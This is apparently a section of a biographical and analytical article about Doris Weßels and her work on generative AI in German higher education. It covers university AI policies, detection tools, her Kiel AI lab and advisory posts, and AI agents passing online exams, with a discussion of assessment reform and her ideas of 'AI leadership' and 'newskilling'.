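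Her figures for the delay came from Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry. Weßels said that almost a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, only 37 percent of German universities had rules for generative AI, set either centrally or by lecturers. The percentage is correct, but it is a share of students, not universities. Of 506 students questioned in early January 2024, 37 percent knew of rules at their university. Bitkom's president, Wintergerst (2024), presented the survey in *Digitale Hochschulen* on 21 March 2024, not 21 April as the interview has it. According to Bitkom's press release, *KI oder Kreide im Hörsaal* (2024), 17 percent knew of central rules and 20 percent of rules set by individual teachers, while 33 percent said there were none and 30 percent didn't know or didn't answer.

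The share of universities with rules could therefore have been quite different, and Bitkom says the survey isn't representative. Bitkom itself made the same mistake as Weßels in its subheading, which presented the 37 percent of students as just under a third of universities.

The other figure she quoted was correct, as 36 percent of the students agreed that digitalisation at their university was failing because teaching staff lacked the skills. But the question was about digitalisation in general, and 79 percent of the same students called their teachers open to it. Better support for her complaint came in June 2024 from Hochschulforum Digitalisierung (2024), which asked 92 university leaders and 245 support staff about AI in teaching. Only about 10 percent of each group said measures were already widely established.

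### Bans and detection

Weßels said in the interview that some university leaders had reflexively announced bans on ChatGPT. In her view, this showed that they knew nothing of the AI writing tools that had been multiplying for years. She named no university. Tübingen was one university that restricted ChatGPT at the time. On 31 January 2023, its leadership told staff and students that students must not use text from ChatGPT in written coursework and exams unless the task justified it and the law allowed it.

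Vogelgesang, Bleher and colleagues (2023), in *Nutzung von ChatGPT in Lehre und Forschung*, quote this rule and consider it unnecessary. At their university, Hohenheim, the rules of good scientific practice already made undisclosed use dishonest, and they expected any attempt to keep AI out of term papers and theses to fail. This is a better argument against bans than saying that universities were ignorant of the older tools, because a university could have known about those and still decided that a free tool every student had heard of required a new rule. Most students had used ChatGPT, but in the Bitkom survey 44 percent wanted it banned for term papers and theses, and 74 percent wanted universities to teach them how to use it properly.

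Weßels's argument about detection was better founded. Some lecturers pasted a student's paper into ChatGPT and asked whether a human had written it, wrongly assuming that ChatGPT looks up facts like a search engine and keeps an archive of everything it has written. ChatGPT answers this question, like any other, by producing a likely continuation, so the answer proves nothing and may change when the lecturer asks again. Weßels added that the practice can violate the student's copyright and privacy.

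Meyer and Weßels had mentioned one purpose-built detector, the GLTR program, in 2020. Vogelgesang and colleagues tried another, OpenAI's own, on a list of references from ChatGPT, and it correctly rated the list as very likely machine-made. They still rejected such results as proof of misconduct. A detector gives only a probability, whereas a plagiarism checker can show a lecturer two identical passages. In January 2026 Weßels gave the *Frankfurter Rundschau* an interview on AI detectors and discrimination against people with autism, according to HAW Kiel.

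### The calmer view from Bochum

On 27 January 2023, the day Weßels spoke to North Rhine-Westphalia's school ministry, a project funded by the same state published a more relaxed assessment. KI:edu.nrw, based at Ruhr University Bochum, had been working on AI writing tools since early 2022 and was preparing a legal opinion for the state's universities. In Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Bochumer Projekt schafft Klarheit zu KI-Tools für NRW-Hochschulen* (2023), Nadine Lordick of the project warned against "blind actionism". She said that pocket calculators and internet search engines had also called established practice into question, and that universities should check their procedures, adapt them and then use the advantages.

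Weßels, by contrast, wrote of a new era. The abstract of her Osnabrück keynote, *Die Transformation der Hochschulprüfungen* (2023), describes generative AI as shaking higher education worldwide to its foundations. The Hohenheim group's view was closer to Bochum's. They quoted her word "milestone" with some reserve and described the excitement as part of a long series of technology panics, including fears in 2000 of a "plagiarism epidemic" that, they said, never came. That example is weaker than it looks, because plagiarism was common and rarely noticed in the German survey of 2009 to 2012.

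The comparison with calculators is only partly helpful. A calculator does one step of a task, and the teacher can still see whether the student set up the problem correctly, whereas ChatGPT can write the whole term paper, including the part the lecturer wanted to grade. Calculators also had a drawback. Christoph Maas, who interviewed Weßels in 2024, gave the example of students who insisted that the square of −2 was −4 because their calculators displayed that result. Weßels replied that some skills recede while new ones emerge.

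The two sides agreed on most practical questions, which is unsurprising because Peter Salden, who led the Bochum project, had written the 2022 article on plagiarism with Weßels and two others. Salden and Leschke (2023) state in *Didaktische und rechtliche Perspektiven auf KI-gestütztes Schreiben in der Hochschulbildung*, the report containing the legal opinion, that the development had been foreseeable for some time. In January, Lordick had made the same point about the limits of plagiarism software that Weßels made in 2020. In a talk that March, Lordick (2023) asked lecturers to reconsider their learning goals, methods and form of examination, the same sequence that Weßels recommended a year later. The legal opinion also found a ban unhelpful and recommended that universities define when students may use the tools, according to Bochum's summary in *Dimensionen Umgang mit KI (LLM/ChatGPT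 + Co)* (2024). It partly answered Weßels's question from 2020 about who owns a generated text, as users may well be able to claim authorship of texts they write with AI support.

Their main difference was over urgency, and it was small. Salden told the state parliament in 2023 that universities should plan for the enormous pace of development, not just for the present situation. Students took up the tools quickly, which supports Weßels's impatience. But Bochum published its legal opinion on 7 March 2023, less than six weeks after warning against haste, and Weßels cited it in her lectures.

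## A generative AI lab, advisory posts and AI agents, since 2025

Weßels's time as a professor in Kiel ended on 28 February 2025. The next day she became scientific director of the Generative AI Future Lab (Zukunftslabor Generative KI) at FuE-Zentrum FH Kiel GmbH, the university's research and development company, according to HAW Kiel. She had set up the lab herself and was already its project leader in October 2024, according to slides she showed in Lübeck. On 14 February 2025 she gave a keynote at the University of Bern on how humans and machines assess skills. In the slides, *Kompetent oder inkompetent?*, Weßels (2025) left the welcome to a digital assistant and listed both the Kiel university and the lab as her affiliations.

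### The lab and its funding

The lab belongs to Schleswig-Holstein's AI Application Centre, in which several of the state's universities work together. The European Regional Development Fund and the state pay for the centre. According to the state's funding guideline, the purpose is to give small and medium-sized firms easy access to applied AI research at the universities (Land Schleswig-Holstein, 2023). A firm brings an idea, and the centre examines it, improves it or develops it further with the firm in an experimental project. The state wanted particular attention to energy efficiency and the climate. The amended guideline also names inventors and start-ups as beneficiaries (Land Schleswig-Holstein, 2025).

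According to Hochschule Flensburg, which also works in the centre, the money comes from the state's economic programme for 2021 to 2027, so the lab will probably need a new funding decision before long.

Weßels and her team run projects in business, science and education. Much of what she has presented under the lab's name concerns education, although a fund for small firms finances the lab. Education and business overlap in the lab's best-documented project, which ran AI agents on online courses and certificates, including some that companies buy for their staff.

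Weßels also still directs AI2Entrepreneur ("AI-Assisted Entrepreneurship Education and Development"), a funded project that she initiated and that began on 1 April 2023. It continues her earlier teaching on founding companies, now with AI as a tool. HAW Kiel lists no funder, partners or results for the project, so its progress is unclear.

### Advisory posts

The posts in this table come from Weßels's CV at HAW Kiel.

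| Kind of body | Post | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Government | AI expert council of Schleswig-Holstein | February 2024 |
| Government | AI expert pool of the City of Vienna | Autumn 2024 |
| Government | AI board of Austria's education ministry | September 2026 |
| Science policy | Working group on AI in higher education, German Science and Humanities Council | November 2024 |
| Public universities and projects | AI-SKILLS, Humboldt University of Berlin | July 2023 |
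| Public universities and projects | KI-Campus 2.0 | 2023 (until 2025) |
| Public universities and projects | AI2PI, an EU-funded teacher academy | April 2025 |
| Public universities and projects | Quality management board, Bielefeld University | Autumn 2026 |
| Foundations | Stifterverband task force on AI in higher education | January 2025 |
| Foundations | Telekom Foundation, trend monitor on AI in education | March 2025 |
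| Companies and private universities | Cornelsen, a schoolbook publisher | March 2025 |
| Companies and private universities | Euro-FH, digital and innovation hub | March 2025 |
| Companies and private universities | VDI Wissensforum, a training provider for engineers | April 2026 |
| Companies and private universities | Euro-FH, board of trustees | May 2026 |

The Science and Humanities Council (Wissenschaftsrat) probably matters most for German universities, because it advises the federal government and the states on them. Weßels advises the state that helps fund her lab. Distance-learning universities such as Euro-FH in Hamburg have more to lose than most if online tests stop working, as Weßels argues they will.

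Weßels continued her older association work alongside her AI posts, and Waterkant Festival (2024) still introduced her as second chair of the digital business association DiWiSH in June of that year. Since July 2025, she has also sat on the jury for the broadcaster NDR's non-fiction book prize.

The best-known recognition of Weßels's work is Bildung.Table's listing of her among ten leading figures in the science category. Biographies sometimes overstate it. In a short biography, Hochschulforum Digitalisierung counts her among the top ten in the whole German-speaking education scene, but the title of the 2025 list suggests a hundred names in all, with ten in each category.

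One product of this committee work is the *AI Master Plan 2030*, which the Stifterverband, an association that funds German science and education, published in 2026. It presents scenarios for how universities could develop as AI changes them. Weßels is one of eighteen authors, led by Niels Pinkwart. Most of the names, including hers, are listed alphabetically, so her position in the list doesn't indicate how much she contributed.

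### From chatbots to agents

In 2023 Weßels told a Bundestag committee that AI agents would come next, and by 2026 they were her main subject. She explained their development to an audience at FernUniversität in Hagen on 14 July in *Mit AI-Agents in die Zukunft der Hochschulbildung* (Weßels, 2026). In 2022, a chatbot answered questions using only the language model. A year later, developers were adding a search step so that the model could retrieve material from a database and use it to write the answer.

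An AI agent receives a task instead of a question. Its language model plans the steps, carries them out with tools such as a web browser, checks the outcome and delivers a result. Since 2025, a coordinating agent has also been able to divide a task among several others.

AI agents matter to examiners mainly because they can complete a test without the student being there. Someone who cheated with a chatbot still had to open the test, copy the questions and enter the answers, and might at least have read them.

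### The end of the unsupervised online test

Weßels tried this on her own teaching in November 2025. She had the AI system Claude build an online test from her lecture notes, then gave the test to another company's agent, which by her account did very well. The agent asked for her approval before submitting the answers, which she marked as important on the slide.

Weßels and Miriam Maibaum argued in the May 2026 issue of *Forschung & Lehre* that AI agents mean the end of the classic online test. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *When AI Agents Pass Exams* summarises the article and the lab's trials. Agents completed standard online courses on the EU's AI Act in roughly 90 minutes, where people need about four hours, and scored above 90 percent. They also passed a project management certification, the theory test for drone pilots and an English test at C2, the highest level of the European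 scale. They reliably solved difficult integrals on Moodle, a learning platform that many German universities use.

The summary omits how often the lab ran each test and how often an agent failed. But Weßels and Maibaum don't need an exact success rate, because a certificate is supposed to show that a particular person has learned something, and it shows very little once an agent can earn it in that person's name. It hardly matters whether the agent takes one hour or four, since the student can do something else in the meantime.

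Weßels and Maibaum call the extreme case "Dead-Loop Learning", in which AI writes the course, an agent takes it, a program marks the answers and the system issues a certificate, all without a human. In January 2023, when a person still had to transfer the text from one AI tool to another, Weßels had called it "grotesque" that AI might soon write papers for AI to mark.

Her Hagen slides include a case from the United States, the AI agent Einstein, which the developer Advait Paliwal released in February 2026. It worked inside the learning platform Canvas and could watch lectures, write papers, take quizzes and post in the course forum. Paliwal called it a cheating tool and wanted to provoke a debate about outdated education. Einstein disappeared within days, but only because the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, which owns the rights to Albert Einstein's name, objected to the trademark infringement,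 so a similar agent could still be released under another name.

### What should replace it

As a remedy, the Duisburg-Essen summary proposes tasks that require students to justify an argument, apply knowledge to a new case or find an open-ended solution. It also proposes that universities combine digital tests with in-person exams, run their own learning platforms and train staff and students in the critical use of AI.

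The in-person exam is the strong part of this. Open-ended tasks do not keep agents out, because language models write arguments and reflections fluently. A university that runs its own platform controls its data and might not need outside firms to watch candidates by webcam, but the platform does not show who is answering the questions at home. Without supervision, better questions will probably work against agents for a short time at most.

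Supervision takes staff, and so do the oral exams that Weßels had predicted in 2023. She pointed her audience in Hagen to an experiment at New York University, where Panos Ipeirotis had AI voice agents conduct oral exams. Voice agents could solve the scheduling problem because they can examine many students at once, but someone would still have to make sure that a human was answering the questions.

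Final theses are harder to move into an exam room because students work on them for months. In *Wissenschaftliche Abschlussarbeiten im KI-Zeitalter*, Weßels, Bils and Budde (2025) looked for ways to assess them that use AI as a thinking tool without undermining good scientific practice. *Hochschule unter Druck* (Hochschulforum Digitalisierung, 2026) documents a festival workshop the three led on the same question on 22 June 2026. *Vier Thesen* (Hochschulforum Digitalisierung, 2026), a poster from the same festival, declares the traditional thesis obsolete if students write it unsupervised and lecturers grade mainly the finished text. It also describes students as caught between being productive users and potential suspects.

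Karl (2026), in *KI*, argues that the need for reform differs greatly between subjects and types of exam. This is a fair correction to talk of a general crisis in exams, but it hardly affects the narrower claim about online tests. A multiple-choice quiz that students take at home needs reform in any subject, even if an anatomy practical can stay as it is.

In *Gesundes Misstrauen gegenüber agentischer KI*, Paaßen and Scharlau (2026) recommend a healthy distrust of AI agents in learning. Weßels is more willing to experiment. In *Von Co-Creation zu Co-Teaching*, Weßels (2026) told an online audience in March that generative AI could stimulate better teaching, with humans and AI sharing the work. In Hagen she praised an experiment with an AI co-teacher in Durham, North Carolina, as "courageous".

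### AI leadership

Weßels uses the term "AI leadership" for the skill people need to answer for what an AI agent does. She defines it as the ability to steer AI systems transparently, thoughtfully and in line with one's values, without handing them the final decision. She dates the term to 2024. In 2025 she applied it to writing with AI tools in a handbook chapter with Isabella Buck, and in April 2026 she and Maibaum wrote a guest column on leading AI agents for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*.

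The question behind the term already appears in the 2021 blog post on who leads whom in science, which opens by defining leadership as a process in which a person or group influences the behaviour of others. If a program can take the person's place in that definition, software is already leading a student who accepts its suggestions one after another. In *Wer führt hier wen?*, Weßels (2026) put nearly the same question to an audience at Kiel University on 28 May.

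AI leadership, as she describes it, includes setting goals, judging technical quality, recognising ethical and legal problems, and deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. The project management association GPM published her post on the subject in January 2026. Much of this is what a project manager does, with software in place of some of the staff. But while a project manager can hold a colleague to account for a mistake, an AI agent can't be accountable for anything, so the person who gave it the task bears the whole responsibility.

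Keeping the final decision is the hard part of the definition. In Weßels's trial, the agent stopped to ask her before it submitted the test, so the decision stayed with her. But a person who approves dozens of these requests a day may soon click without reading. They would still formally make the decision, and the definition does not distinguish this from real control.

Universities would also need dedicated staff to manage AI agents. Weßels asked Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, which new posts would be worthwhile, and compared its answer with a 2026 report by Stefan Göllner and colleagues. The model's answer was a core team of two to five people, with a coordinator, an engineer and a specialist in teaching with AI. It also included a caution that engineers would be hard to recruit on public-sector pay. The report's list of roles had no teaching specialist but included an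 ethics officer and experts on data governance.

In *Geliebte oder bedrohliche „Zauberlehrlinge“?*, Weßels (2026) compared research agents to the sorcerer's apprentice, who in Goethe's ballad sets a broom to work and can't stop it. Her examples include the Science Context Protocol from Shanghai, which is meant to connect autonomous research agents worldwide and already offers more than 1,600 tools. She asked who is liable when agents produce false results, and how to judge a scientist's achievement once agents publish by themselves. She concluded that research agents need their own rules. She was surely right that the usual rules don't fit, since they assume a human author who can explain the work.

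### Newskilling and the fear of losing skills

If AI does more of the work, people may forget how to do it or never learn, which specialists call deskilling. Reinmann (2023) examined this problem for universities in *Deskilling durch Künstliche Intelligenz?* and noted that it played a fairly small part in the debate on AI. By February 2026, Weßels and Maibaum thought the discussion was neglecting the opposite, the new skills that arise from using AI. In Forschung & Lehre, they called these skills the discussion's "blind spot" and named them "newskilling".

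They define newskilling as a learning process, triggered by interacting with generative AI, in which people acquire new skills, partly without noticing. For lecturers, some of these skills are technical, such as knowing a model's limits, refining a request over several rounds and checking the output. Others concern the lecturers themselves, who should question their own effect on students, keep testing how well they adapt and recognise what they do better than a machine. AI leadership is the organisational part of newskilling.

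The idea is a useful reminder that a list of losses is incomplete, but the definition can't show what happens to people. A lecturer who uses a chatbot every day may become good at finding its errors, or may just get used to them. To find out which, researchers would have to test people's skills before and after they use AI, and preferably compare them with people who had not used it.

In a briefing on deskilling for the Austrian parliament, the technology assessment institute of the Austrian Academy of Sciences (ÖAW-ITA, 2026) calls AI's effects on the labour market unclear and sees a need for training and social policy.

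Newskilling and deskilling also depend on each other. Checking an AI-generated lesson on the French Revolution requires knowledge of the French Revolution, which students may not acquire if AI writes their essays. Newskilling of this kind works well for people like Weßels, who learned their subjects before the tools existed, but it is much less certain to work for first-year students. She evidently sees the danger, since the IT news site Golem headlined an April 2026 interview with her "The goal isn't to think less" (in translation).

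A chatbot user at least has to read, object and ask again, and Weßels and Maibaum expect learning to happen in that exchange. Most of it disappears with an agent, which needs only a task at the beginning and perhaps an approval at the end. In Hagen, Weßels distinguished "New-Skilling 1.0", for chatbots, from "2.0", for agents. She showed the skills for 2.0 as a blank area and asked the audience for ideas.

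Two months later, in *Sich selbst verbessernde KI als Herausforderung* (2026), Weßels, Maibaum and two colleagues asked how AI that helps to improve itself would affect higher education and offered recommendations for adaptable universities. One of the colleagues was Eike Meyer, with whom Weßels had written about paraphrasing tools in 2020.
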